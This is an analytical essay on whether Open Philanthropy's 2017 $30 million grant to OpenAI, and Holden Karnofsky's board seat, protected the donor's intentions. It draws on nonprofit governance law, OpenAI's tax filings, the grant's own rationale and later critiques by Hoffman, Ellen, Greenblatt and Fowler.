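# Can a large donor's board seat at an AI lab protect the donor's intentions for the money?

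## What a donor gets with a board seat, and the 2017 grant to OpenAI

A donor who gives a large sum to an AI lab sometimes also takes a seat on its board, hoping to ensure that the money serves its intended purpose. The main example dates from March 2017, when Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab little more than a year old. Open Philanthropy was a San Francisco grantmaker that had made the risks of advanced AI one of its focus areas. The grant came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director.

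The $30 million grant was general support, which OpenAI could spend on any of its work, and came to $10 million a year for three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Karnofsky and one other director, whom Open Philanthropy did not name, would jointly oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Karnofsky planned to visit roughly once a week for all-hands and other meetings. He expected to argue for research on alignment (how to get AI systems to do what people intend) so far as promising work existed, intensive study of the policy problems that AI might raise, and good basic research. Open Philanthropy would review the partnership informally each year and more thoroughly at the end of the three years, when it would consider renewal. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds much of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking, published the same financial terms and account of the seat.

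OpenAI had first asked Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this grant, which did not restrict the money to a particular line of research and gave Open Philanthropy a board seat.

The $30 million grant was large for OpenAI at the time. According to the tax returns on ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page, contributions came to $33.2 million in 2017, $49.9 million in 2018 and $33.6 million in 2019, so the grant would be about a quarter of the three years' total. Single years are a poor guide because the returns record a gift when it arrives. According to OpenAI's *Schedule O* for 2018, one $20 million pledge from 2017 appears only in the 2018 figure. OpenAI says that as a nonprofit it raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk, one of its founders, and more than $90 million from everyone else, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon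 Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). Open Philanthropy was therefore a major donor but not the only one, and it wrote that it was comfortable with its share of the funding because OpenAI had other significant sources.

Karnofsky appears as an unpaid director in every return from 2017 to 2021. The seat thus outlasted the three years of planned payments.

### How a nonprofit board works

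A nonprofit's board of directors formally controls it. Karnofsky describes the usual arrangement in *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*, an essay based on his years on several boards and his dealings with many more. Three to ten people, most with jobs elsewhere, sit on the board and meet every few months. The chief executive runs the organisation and sets much of the agenda, and the directors mostly approve what the staff bring them. Yet a majority of the directors can do almost anything, including dismissing the chief executive, adding or removing directors, and closing the organisation down.

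Under California's nonprofit law, according to the state's attorney general, the board must exercise or direct all corporate powers and cannot delegate the final say to anyone. *What Every Nonprofit Board Member Should Know*, a guide from Adler & Colvin, the law firm that handled the correspondence over OpenAI's tax exemption, cites a court that struck down one board's attempt to give a manager complete control of its property in return for periodic reports. OpenAI was a Delaware corporation registered in California, and its own rules likewise allowed the board to delegate only under the board's ultimate direction.

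Those rules are public because the lab had to file them with California's charity registry. Under the certificate and bylaws attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), the board had between one and seven directors with one vote each, and a majority of those present at a valid meeting decided. The president, who was also the chief executive, served at the board's pleasure. Some nonprofits have a wider body of members who elect the board, as a club does. At OpenAI the directors were themselves the only members. In that capacity they alone elected directors, once a year, removed them with or without cause, and amended the bylaws. (The certificate, a month older than the bylaws, provides for no members at all. The result is the same, since nobody outside the board had a vote.)

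A majority of the directors could remove another director by written consent, without a meeting or prior notice, before that person had a chance to argue. They could do this because they elected and removed directors in their role as members, and members could act without a meeting if a majority consented in writing. When the directors acted as a board without meeting, all of them had to consent.

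An ordinary company's shareholders own it, gain or lose money by its results, and can vote out its directors. OpenAI had no stock and so no shareholders. Karnofsky says nonprofit directors have "zero accountability" because only the other directors can dismiss them. This slightly overstates their legal position, since the California Attorney General has primary responsibility for supervising charities in the state and can bring civil suits and criminal charges. But the office's charity enforcement concentrates on mismanagement and on assets diverted from their intended use, which are different from a lab honestly spending its money on a research strategy its donor dislikes.

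The board seat gave Karnofsky one vote, notice of meetings, and a right to examine the books for purposes related to his role. The law required him to use these for OpenAI's benefit, not Open Philanthropy's. The same duty limits what any donor's director (a board member who holds the seat because of the donor's gift) can do. The bylaws gave donors no right to appoint a director, keep one in place or name a successor. A separate agreement could have promised such rights, but Open Philanthropy mentions none in its account of the grant. On the published terms, the other directors had agreed to give Karnofsky the seat and could decline to renew it.

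OpenAI's board was small and close to its management. After Musk left in February 2018, its members were Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Sam Altman and Karnofsky (OpenAI 2018). OpenAI's tax return for that year lists Brockman as chief technology officer, Sutskever as research director and Altman as president, but gives Karnofsky no post other than director. OpenAI planned to add directors, and the same return lists three more.

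OpenAI has adopted a new structure since Open Philanthropy made its grant. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose charter requires its directors to weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the California Attorney General (2025), the nonprofit's board appoints and can remove the company's directors.

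### Grants, investments and restricted gifts

The $30 million was a donation, though people sometimes speak of it as though it had bought a stake. An investor in a company receives shares, which normally bring a vote on who sits on the board and a claim on profits, and which the investor may be able to sell. A donor to OpenAI in 2017 received no shares and none of these rights. The certificate irrevocably dedicated the lab's property to its charitable purposes and barred any private person from taking a share of its income. If the lab closed, whatever remained after its debts would go to another charity or to government, not back to the donors.

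So a donor who wants some hold over a gift has to arrange it before the money leaves. One way is to pay in tranches, instalments that the donor can withhold if the recipient fails to meet agreed conditions. The 2017 grant had instalments, but Open Philanthropy published no condition on the second or third. (What it published was a summary of its reasoning, and the grant agreement itself may have contained more.)

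A donor can also restrict the gift, so that the recipient may lawfully spend it only on a stated purpose. Open Philanthropy has made grants both for general work and for single projects. Its page for *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* lists related grants, including $2.5 million to GovAI, a research group on AI governance, for general support, and $358,850 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a project on tests that would show when an AI system has reached a dangerous capability. GovAI can spend its grant on salaries, rent or whichever study it thinks best. If the terms of the other grant bind the institute to the project, it cannot move the money to other work, however worthwhile.

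Under OpenAI's bylaws, the lab kept "complete control and discretion" over the use of every contribution unless the board resolved otherwise in a particular case. A donor who wanted to restrict a gift would have needed the board's specific agreement.

The law still limits how a charity can use general support. Under a California statute reproduced in Nonprofit Law Blog's *Charitable Trust Doctrine*, a charity that accepts a contribution holds it in a charitable trust and must use it for the declared charitable purposes for which it sought the money. OpenAI's declared purposes, though, were so broad that almost any AI research would fit them. The certificate committed the lab to funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology, to benefiting the public, and to seeking to release technology as open source "when applicable".

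### What it would mean to protect the donor's intentions

A donor's intentions here are what the donor wanted the gift to achieve, whether or not the terms say so. Protecting them can mean at least three things, and a gift can succeed at one and fail at another.

In the narrowest sense, protecting a donor's intentions means that the lab spends the money on the stated purpose, which an accountant can check if the purpose is definite. A broader meaning is that the lab as a whole moves towards the donor's goals, including in decisions that don't involve the donor's money. Protection can also mean that the donor is able to stop the work or withdraw support if the lab goes the wrong way. Suppose a lab takes $10 million restricted to safety research and spends all of it on safety researchers, but also rushes out products that the donor thinks reckless. The lab has kept to the restriction while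 acting against the donor's wider goals, and a donor who has already paid in full may be unable to stop the work or withdraw support.

Open Philanthropy expected the grant's main benefits to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from what the money would pay for. It wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" those benefits, above all the chance to play a part in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It thought general support would probably do some good by itself, but it gave this much, in this form, to influence OpenAI's conduct and to gain the relationships and understanding of the field that would come from working closely with a leading lab.

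A test of spending alone would therefore be a poor way to judge the grant. OpenAI could pass it by doing almost any AI research, even work the donor had doubts about. Open Philanthropy recorded that it had disagreed with the emphasis OpenAI placed, at its launch, on distributing AI broadly. It thought wide distribution might reduce risk, but that limiting distribution might too, if labs needed to keep some breakthroughs secure to prevent misuse or accidents. By 2017 it was no longer aware of a clear disagreement, but the certificate still included the commitment to open source. If OpenAI had published everything, it would have followed its chartered purpose but, in some circumstances, worked against what its donor wanted.

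Conduct is much harder to check than spending, as the questions Open Philanthropy set itself show. It would ask whether the partnership had produced concrete differences in OpenAI's activities "and/or changes in our thinking". Changes in the donor's thinking may be valuable, but they don't protect its intentions at the lab. The key questions for renewal were whether OpenAI appeared to be a significant positive force for reducing AI risk, and/or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it to become one. OpenAI could meet the first test without any help from Karnofsky, particularly since Open Philanthropy already regarded its leaders as highly aligned with its own values. There was no published target for safety staff, safety spending or any policy OpenAI should adopt, so an outsider has no agreed baseline for measuring what the seat changed.

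Open Philanthropy may not have wanted a precise written purpose for the grant. It wrote that plans reaching ten or more years ahead are very hard to make, and that a close working relationship would help it respond to whatever happened better than supporting any one line of research would. A precise purpose might therefore have become outdated within a few years. Without one, however, the intention was left largely to the judgement of the donor and its director, and Open Philanthropy expected that it and OpenAI might come to disagree.

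Under the published terms, Open Philanthropy could decline to renew the grant after three years, and Karnofsky could resign from the board at any time by giving notice. Open Philanthropy claimed no right to recover money already paid. After it paid the last $10 million, it could exert financial pressure only through the prospect of another grant.

People hold roughly three views of such seats. Some think a seat is worth having because it gives the donor knowledge and a voice while decisions are still open. Others think it mainly helps the lab. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued within weeks of the grant that OpenAI's real gain was Open Philanthropy's endorsement. A third group thinks written terms, such as restrictions and conditional instalments, protect a donor better than a board member can. Whether a seat can protect the donor's intentions depends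 on how much a director can learn about the lab, what a single vote can decide, what the lab has reason to do when following the donor's wishes would hurt it, and whether a donor who is overruled can go to court.

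## The case for taking the seat

When Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI, it explained why it wanted a board seat. Its reasoning, which later defenders have largely built on, starts from a view about which organisations would matter if powerful AI came soon.

### Open Philanthropy's reasoning in 2017

Open Philanthropy wanted to become closely involved with a leading lab in industry, by which it meant anything outside academia and government. It was looking for labs that employed top researchers, were advancing the state of the art, and were explicitly trying to build transformative AI, which is roughly AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. It thought OpenAI and Google's DeepMind fitted best. The company Vicarious might have fitted too, but it published too little about its research for Open Philanthropy to be confident.

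Open Philanthropy expected labs like these to be essential to its goals. If AI research moved from universities into industry, people working on safety would need somewhere in industry to work. A leading lab that took the risks seriously would also make the subject more respectable elsewhere and give researchers a career in it. If transformative AI looked close, the leading labs would help shape policy discussions.

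The donor thought its work on AI would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. In that case, it thought OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important, with far more influence over events than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. If it funded only safety groups, it might have no connection to the people making the main decisions in the situation that worried it most.

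Open Philanthropy's distrust of long-range plans was also a reason to work closely with a lab. If a donor in 2017 pays for a decade of safety research on one kind of AI system, and the leading labs move to another kind five years later, much of the money might be wasted. A donor who works closely with a leading lab has a better chance of seeing the change coming, and can raise any problems the new systems bring.

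On the board, Karnofsky expected to advocate alignment research, policy analysis and basic research. This fit this preference for flexibility, since none of it committed OpenAI to a particular project or budget. OpenAI was already spending most of its effort on technical research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to improve OpenAI's connections with groups that studied AI risk, such as the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that Open Philanthropy also funded.

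Open Philanthropy made such a large grant because it was willing to spend a lot for a relatively small chance of a very large impact. Karnofsky calls this approach hits-based giving, and he explained it in an interview, *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). A donor might make ten grants that each have a 90% chance of failing, and a single huge success can justify all ten. He compared this with venture capital. His examples included the research behind the contraceptive pill and the crop breeding that led to the Green Revolution, both of which relied heavily on private donors. He admitted that the case studies he had learned from were cherry-picked.

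Open Philanthropy published no estimate of the chance that its seat would make a difference, so the numbers here are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Suppose there is a 20% chance that transformative AI comes early, a 50% chance that OpenAI is then one of the labs that matter most, and a 10% chance that a director changes an important decision there for the better. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance that the seat makes a difference. The grant is then worthwhile if changing that decision would do more than 100 times as much good as spending the $30 million elsewhere. People who think AI could affect the whole of humanity's future may find that easy to accept. But if the director's chance of changing the decision is 0.1% rather than 10%, the change would have to do more than 10,000 times as much good as spending the money elsewhere.

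The estimate of the director's influence matters as much as the forecasts about AI, but Open Philanthropy said much less to support it. It expected good conversations because the two organisations shared values but started from different assumptions, both were uncertain, they were in the same city, and some of their staff already knew each other. It didn't explain why Karnofsky's view would prevail if OpenAI's managers listened to him and still disagreed.

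Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this. These ties probably made frank discussion easier, which was part of what it hoped to gain from the partnership. It had also relied heavily on the views of its technical advisers, a group that included these two OpenAI employees, in deciding which labs were most important. The friendships existed before the board seat, so at least some of the relationship didn't depend on the seat.

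Open Philanthropy's general approach to grants helps explain why it saw no need for detailed terms. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that, by default, the best thing it could do was find someone who was already excellent and broadly shared its aims, and support them with "very few strings attached". Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI's leaders met that description. A donor who trusts a lab's leaders but can't predict what they will face may think a director who talks to them regularly is more useful than a contract. That reasoning is much weaker if the donor's trust is misplaced or the leaders change their minds.

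### Later defences of the grant

Karnofsky defended the grant some years later, when the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked him about the risk of Open Philanthropy's giving doing harm. Some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world because it sped up AI and added to the hype, which leaves less time to prepare. Karnofsky agreed that faster progress was bad if nothing else changed. But he thought OpenAI had also done good things and set important precedents (he didn't say which), and that it was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place.

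He also thought that people should judge the grant separately from OpenAI as a whole. Much of its purpose, he told the Dwarkesh Podcast, was to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time and to take part in its early decisions. He said that this had brought benefits. (The published transcript of his overall verdict is garbled. Read literally, he denies that this was "one of the better grants we've made, not one of the worse ones", but he probably meant that it was one of the better ones.)

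The later account makes a somewhat different case from the one Open Philanthropy made in 2017. Then, the main attraction of a close relationship was that the donor could respond to events many years away. In the later account, the attraction is the chance to influence OpenAI while it was young. A few years on the board might be enough for that, if early decisions about who controls the lab and what it promises are hard to reverse. But to respond to later events, the donor needs a director who is still on the board or some other way to influence the lab. Karnofsky's seat lasted about four of the 20 years Open Philanthropy was thinking about.

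The defence based on early influence therefore seems stronger, but it depends on the early decisions lasting. OpenAI has since changed its structure considerably, although a nonprofit still has formal control. Karnofsky didn't identify a decision from his time on the board that still constrains OpenAI.

An anonymous online commenter, who had reviewed some of the 2016 communications that preceded the grant and discussed them with Karnofsky, has given a more detailed defence. The commenter said it was hard to know what any director had changed, because nobody can observe what the board would have done without them. In general terms, the commenter said, Karnofsky made room for concerns about safety and governance and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time and energy on them.

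That is plausible, and it could matter a good deal at a small lab where a few people made most of the decisions. But the commenter didn't name any decision that changed as a result. The account also relied partly on Karnofsky's own recollections, and the commenter wrote about the donors as "we". This makes the account useful evidence of what people on the donor's side believe the seat achieved, but not independent confirmation.

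The same commenter thought OpenAI had given Open Philanthropy the seat fairly readily. Young organisations often offer board seats to their major backers, and Sam Altman had been happy for Open Philanthropy to join but would not have minded much if it declined. If so, Karnofsky could expect a friendly hearing, but OpenAI probably didn't badly need the money, which would have limited Open Philanthropy's ability to apply pressure by threatening to withhold more.

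Critics of the grant worry that it helped OpenAI move faster. The commenter was all but certain that OpenAI would have started without it. They thought OpenAI would probably have run low on money sooner and brought forward its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its for-profit arm, or that its other early funders might have promised more. The commenter doubted that the grant had accelerated AI and hoped that it had slowed AI down.

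Another participant in the discussion replied that advanced AI research is unpredictable, so more money buys more chances of a breakthrough. If each attempt costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a very impressive result, $30 million would fund 30 attempts, with about a 26% chance of at least one such result. This critic accepted that the grant adds less if the lab has plenty of other funding. With $100 million already available, another $30 million would raise the chance of success from about 63% to 73%. The first commenter pointed out that OpenAI's original funders had pledged up to $1 billion, and if OpenAI could have drawn on all of it, the grant would have made almost no difference.

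These numbers are only illustrative, and it is hard to say how much of the pledged money would have arrived. But a donor that thinks rapid progress is dangerous has to count any acceleration as a downside of taking the seat. If the grant did delay OpenAI's for-profit arm, the money caused the delay, so Open Philanthropy could have had that benefit without taking a board seat.

### What changed between 2017 and 2021

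Open Philanthropy's own review questions are a reasonable way to judge the seat. It planned to look for changes at OpenAI and in its own thinking, and to ask whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading research groups and how far the two organizations agreed on the main issues about AI risk.

OpenAI clearly remained a leading group. That supports Open Philanthropy's choice of lab, an impressive judgement in early 2017, but it is weak evidence about the seat. The other questions are harder to answer because OpenAI did several things during Karnofsky's term that Open Philanthropy would probably have welcomed with or without the seat.

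One was alignment research. In June 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. Versions of this method later became a standard way to make language models more helpful and less harmful. In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to do the research needed to make advanced AI safe. It also promised to stop competing with another project, and start helping it, if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. (OpenAI uses the term for highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.)

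OpenAI also became more cautious about distributing its work, the subject of its original disagreement with Open Philanthropy. It said in the Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. In 2019 it released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it worried about misuse. In 2020 it gave only approved developers access to its newer models, through a private test, and reviewed every application before launch, according to its tax filing for that year.

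Much of this was under way before Karnofsky joined the board, so he may not deserve credit for it, even though it resembles what he had hoped to encourage. Christiano and Amodei, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on the training method, were already at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy made the grant, and the paper came out about three months later. OpenAI said the Charter reflected a strategy it had refined over two years, with feedback from many people inside and outside the organisation. That period began about a year before the grant.

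The same is true of the move away from openness. Open Philanthropy noted in its 2017 account that OpenAI had already published material consistent with keeping some breakthroughs secure. Later, OpenAI also had a commercial reason to restrict access, because a lab that wants to sell the use of a model has less reason to give it away. Karnofsky may have strengthened any of these tendencies or helped stop OpenAI from abandoning them, but the timing doesn't suggest that he started them.

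Showing that the seat changed something would take an example of a decision that Karnofsky proposed or opposed, and some evidence that OpenAI would otherwise have decided differently. Neither his later defence nor the anonymous one provides this. Influence on a board often leaves little trace, particularly when a director persuades a colleague before a meeting or when managers drop a plan because they expect objections. So the lack of a clear example is only weak evidence that the seat had no effect. But without one, the strongest claims for the seat depend mainly on trusting the people who make them.

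### Open Philanthropy's published reviews

Open Philanthropy could judge what the seat had achieved much better than outsiders could, but it published very little about the results of its planned reviews.

Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* that OpenAI accounted for $30 million of the about $40 million Open Philanthropy gave in AI grants that year. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had completed an internal review of the impact of its AI grants and the lessons learned, and that it might publish a summary later. Most of Open Philanthropy's grants were still no more than a couple of years old, and the successes he picked out were in criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare.

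In a 2018 interview with Wiblin and Harris, Karnofsky said he thought philanthropy typically needed five to 20 years to show its impact. In AI, he looked for intermediate signs such as more people doing safety research, especially with Open Philanthropy's funding. That is a sensible way to follow the growth of a field, but it doesn't help much in judging the effect of a board seat. The number of safety researchers at OpenAI could rise because of Karnofsky, the company's managers, or growing interest in the subject.

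The next three annual reviews don't mention OpenAI. Karnofsky (2019), in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, said that Open Philanthropy was building a team to assess its impact somewhat independently of the staff who made the grants. It hoped to understand at least one or two groups of grants much better by 2020. Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* that the organisation had finished one major case study and was working on several shorter ones. It kept them internal, in many cases because they drew on frank conversations with grantees and others that weren't suitable for publication.

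The three years of planned funding for OpenAI ended in 2020, when the more thorough review was due. But Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* that Open Philanthropy had temporarily given impact evaluation a lower priority because of staff changes and a greater emphasis on finding new causes, and that it didn't expect significant progress on evaluation in 2021. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in late 2025, may have reviewed the OpenAI grant privately, but it doesn't appear to have published such a review under either name.

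Open Philanthropy had shown that it was willing to evaluate its own involvement in a grant publicly. In 2015 it gave $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI and other technologies, to help fund research projects that the institute was selecting. About a year and a half into those projects, it published a follow-up (Open Philanthropy, 2017) on whether it had taken part in the selection as it expected, what impact its involvement had, and what it had learned. Institute staff reviewed the follow-up before it was published. The grant was about 4% of the size of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI.

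An equally open account of the OpenAI grant would have been harder to write. The institute was funding research projects, and many of their results were likely to be public. A director learns much of what he knows in confidence and has to keep working with the people he would be writing about. According to a second-hand report, again from an online discussion, someone at Open Philanthropy believed the seat had led to positive changes but couldn't describe them because of a confidentiality agreement. I give that report little weight on its own. If it is accurate, Open Philanthropy may have good reasons for thinking the seat worked, but another donor considering a similar seat can't use them.

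## The case that the seat helps the lab more than the donor

Hoffman concluded that, in return for the board seat, OpenAI wanted a respected donor's endorsement more than it wanted the money from the 2017 grant. Defenders of the grant mostly discuss what Open Philanthropy got from the seat.

### Hoffman's argument about the price

Open Philanthropy's $30 million was 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's founders and early backers had pledged. Hoffman thought the low price was a bad sign, though some people thought Open Philanthropy had found a bargain. A lab that expects $1 billion has little use for another 3%, so if it gives up a board seat for that amount, it probably wants something else. The obvious candidate was Open Philanthropy's public support for OpenAI as a project that would make AI safer as well as more capable. If so, the donor gave up a lot for the seat, because much of what it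 gave was its reputation rather than money.

In the comments below his essay, Hoffman said he was less worried about people who already followed AI safety than about someone who came to the field a year later and wanted to know where to give money. He expected that person to find OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants and take the grant as a recommendation. Open Philanthropy also funded other safety groups, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Hoffman thought that if it funded everyone else in the field and didn't speak out about OpenAI's problems, the newcomer might conclude that the whole field approved of OpenAI.

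The grant's size made the recommendation look stronger. By Hoffman's count, it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) describes a later grant, made in October of that year, of $3.75 million over three years, an eighth as much.

Hoffman did not object to Karnofsky advising OpenAI. He wrote that if the lab had simply asked Karnofsky to come and talk, there would have been no reason to suspect a large hidden downside. He thought a donation in return for a seat was different because each side was giving the other something.

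### How much of OpenAI's money came from the grant

The 3% figure compares a grant payable over three years with pledges that might take much longer to arrive. OpenAI had said at its launch that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the $1 billion in the next few years. The tax returns on ProPublica's page give a better basis for comparison (figures in millions of dollars):

| Year | Donations received | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
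|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13.8 | 11.2 | 2.6 |
| 2017 | 33.2 | 28.7 | 7.1 |
| 2018 | 49.9 | 51.5 | 2.2 |
| 2019 | 33.6 | 3.3 | 30.8 |

OpenAI received $130.5 million in these four years, about 13% of the original pledge. A $30 million grant would be 23% of the donations, nearly eight times Hoffman's figure. OpenAI's later figures for money raised from Musk and everyone else give roughly the same share.

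Stopping the count in 2019 is sensible because OpenAI created its for-profit arm that year, and the nonprofit then did much less itself. Fortune (2026) reported that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million to $3.3 million.

Shares for a single year are less reliable. If Open Philanthropy paid its first $10 million in 2017, that was 30% of the donations OpenAI received that year, or 19% if the total includes the $20 million pledge that arrived in 2018.

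The $30 million grant was a significant amount of money for OpenAI. It would have funded the lab for more than two and a half years at the 2016 rate of spending, though for only seven months at the 2018 rate. The lab had just $2.6 million in net assets at the end of 2016, but it wasn't necessarily short of money, since its backers may have been sending more as needed. Still, Hoffman's argument requires the grant to have been trivial to OpenAI, which it probably wasn't. A lab might well offer one seat on a board of up to seven to a donor that supplies nearly a quarter of its donations, even if it doesn't value the donor's endorsement.

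Hoffman couldn't have known these totals in April 2017. OpenAI may still have wanted the endorsement as well as the money, but given the totals, the low price is no longer good evidence that it did.

The anonymous commenter who thought OpenAI had given up the seat fairly readily was almost certainly Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Good Ventures with his wife, Cari Tuna. A forum page that collects his comments includes one from the same exchange. His account supports Hoffman's premise that OpenAI could have managed without the grant, but it is harder to reconcile with Hoffman's conclusion. If Altman didn't much mind whether Open Philanthropy joined, he can't have been very eager for its endorsement. Moskovitz was in a good position to know, but he was also defending a grant made with his own money.

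### Other explanations for the seat

Several commenters on Hoffman's essay thought he had overlooked more ordinary explanations. One was that OpenAI valued Karnofsky's advice and would have given him a seat without a donation. Asking for one might just have made it easier to refuse other organisations that wanted a seat. Hoffman thought most of this was probably true, but that it added detail to his explanation without replacing it. He also noted that giving up Karnofsky's time was a substantial sacrifice for Open Philanthropy.

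Another commenter suggested that both sides saw the grant as a trial. If it went well, Open Philanthropy might keep giving $10 million a year or more, so the seat could bring OpenAI much more than $30 million. This fits Open Philanthropy's plan to consider renewal after three years. OpenAI's nonprofit received only $2.7 million in donations from all sources in 2020 and about $3,000 in 2021, so it can't have received another $10 million instalment in either year. But in 2017 both sides may still have hoped that the grant would be renewed.

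The most direct challenge came from a commenter called Aceso Under Glass, who disclosed a friendship with someone closely connected to both organisations. She asked for evidence that OpenAI needed Open Philanthropy to make it respectable, since it had famous founders, plenty of funding and, as far as she knew, all the talent it wanted. Another commenter couldn't think of anyone who had concluded that OpenAI must be serious about safety because it was working with Open Philanthropy. Hoffman replied that he was worried about what people would think later. That worry is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI needed the endorsement.

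The donor may also benefit from endorsing the lab, although Hoffman assumed that an endorsement which helps the lab hurts the donor. Open Philanthropy (2017) hoped that close involvement with a leading lab would make safety research more respectable, at a time when many AI researchers thought worries about advanced AI were eccentric. The endorsement does hurt the donor if the lab later behaves badly and people continue to trust it because of the donor.

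### The dilemma

Hoffman argued that if the $30 million grant didn't make OpenAI substantially bigger, OpenAI was presumably getting something other than money. If it did, Open Philanthropy was expanding a lab that he believed was making AI more dangerous. He had explained this belief earlier that month in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. People worried about superintelligent AI had wanted researchers to learn how to give AI the right goals before making it more powerful, and he thought OpenAI was increasing the danger they had warned about.

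The tax returns suggest that the grant did make OpenAI bigger. But as Aceso Under Glass pointed out, if supporting OpenAI increases the risk of catastrophe, it is a mistake whatever the price of the seat.

A donor can also accept that its money speeds up a lab and still think the grant worthwhile if its director improves the lab's conduct enough to compensate. Open Philanthropy was more optimistic, since it expected general support for OpenAI to do some good even without the partnership. The dilemma is much more serious for a donor who shares Hoffman's view of the lab. Such a donor relies entirely on its director's influence, and nobody has publicly identified a decision that Karnofsky changed.

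### The criticism of 2023 and 2024

The argument revived after ChatGPT made OpenAI famous. Remmelt Ellen's *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (2023) listed the grant alongside investments in DeepMind and Anthropic by other funders worried about AI risk. Ellen asked what would have happened without this early money, regardless of what the funders intended.

Ryan Greenblatt replied that the OpenAI grant was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made, judged by how much good it did that would not otherwise have happened. He thought the seat had made it easier to influence OpenAI and had increased the emphasis on alignment. Another participant, Nick Laing, objected that even a 0.001% contribution to the race between AI companies might outweigh the benefits. Greenblatt answered that he would gladly accept a race 0.001% faster if OpenAI became 5% more focused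 on alignment. For scale, 0.001% of 20 years is less than two hours. But Greenblatt thought the real acceleration was probably much larger, and neither he nor Laing could measure the change in OpenAI's focus.

Greenblatt saw the endorsement as the main possible harm. Many people from effective altruism, a movement with close ties to Open Philanthropy that tries to work out how to do the most good, had gone to work at OpenAI. He guessed that people with such motives had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, a much larger effect than he attributed to the money. He didn't think the grant was the reason most of them were there, but if it accounted for just 1% of their effect, then by his estimate it brought advanced AI forward by about two to 11 days. He still thought their presence at OpenAI was probably good overall, because of the safety work they did and the influence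 they gained.

This version of Hoffman's argument is more persuasive than the one about price because it doesn't assume that OpenAI was seeking an endorsement. But it does assume that the grant affected where people worked, and other things influenced that too. Remmelt Ellen also criticised 80,000 Hours, a careers service with many readers in effective altruism, for advertising jobs at AI labs. 80,000 Hours removed one of the jobs he had flagged but continued to list others. Those listings could have sent people to OpenAI even if Karnofsky had never joined its board.

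One participant in the 2023 discussion thought the grant had already proved worthwhile, because OpenAI had just promised 20% of its computing power to alignment. Another, Will Aldred, noted that the promise covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had already secured, spread over four years. He cited an estimate that the computing power used in training was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow roughly 300-fold in four years, and 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 0.1% of the 2027 amount. The promise also came after Karnofsky had left the board, so it is doubtful evidence that the seat was useful.

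Stephen Fowler made a harsher criticism in 2024, arguing that OpenAI was neglecting safety and that Open Philanthropy should have expected this because people rarely turn down great wealth and power. He wrote that the people who made the grant had suffered no consequences and so had little reason to be careful. He concluded that nobody involved should make decisions about AI safety again, though he acknowledged that he didn't know how Open Philanthropy worked internally.

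Fowler also thought the grant had helped OpenAI look safer than it was and encouraged people to work there. He considered its effect on governance underwhelming, since the board had tried to remove Altman in November 2023 and failed. One critic replied that prediction markets had at first given Altman a good chance of staying out. If Altman had stayed out, Fowler would presumably have judged the effect on governance differently, so the failure doesn't show that the grant was obviously bad when Open Philanthropy made it. Fowler said this changed his view slightly.

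Others thought his remedy would do harm, because grantmakers who lose their jobs whenever a large bet fails will avoid large bets, including good ones. They will rarely suffer for the opportunities they ignore, because few people notice those. One participant suggested judging grantmakers by how they had treated people who disagreed with them. Another wanted a detailed investigation and thought the people involved would be more likely to cooperate if nobody threatened them.

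These are good objections to punishing people for a bad outcome, but weaker objections to holding them to account. A published review of the partnership would have let outsiders see whether Open Philanthropy had made a reasonable bet. Without one, Fowler's critics had little more evidence on that question than he did.

### Whether the seat discouraged criticism

A donor with a board seat has reasons to keep its criticism of the lab private. The donor's director learns things in confidence and owes loyalty to the lab. Karnofsky also needed the other directors to re-elect him each year. Raising a problem at a meeting may seem more useful than publishing it, particularly if publishing it would make the lab's managers less open. And a donor that has given a lab $30 million will be embarrassed to announce that the lab is dangerous.

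Donors do get blamed for what their grantees do. Moskovitz recalled that people in San Francisco disliked him and his wife for supporting the district attorney Chesa Boudin. Their only connection with Boudin was a 2019 grant, for unrelated work, to a group that later backed him. They published a clarification, which helped only a little. This kind of blame could lead a donor to play down a grantee's faults to protect its own reputation, or to criticise the grantee openly to distance itself.

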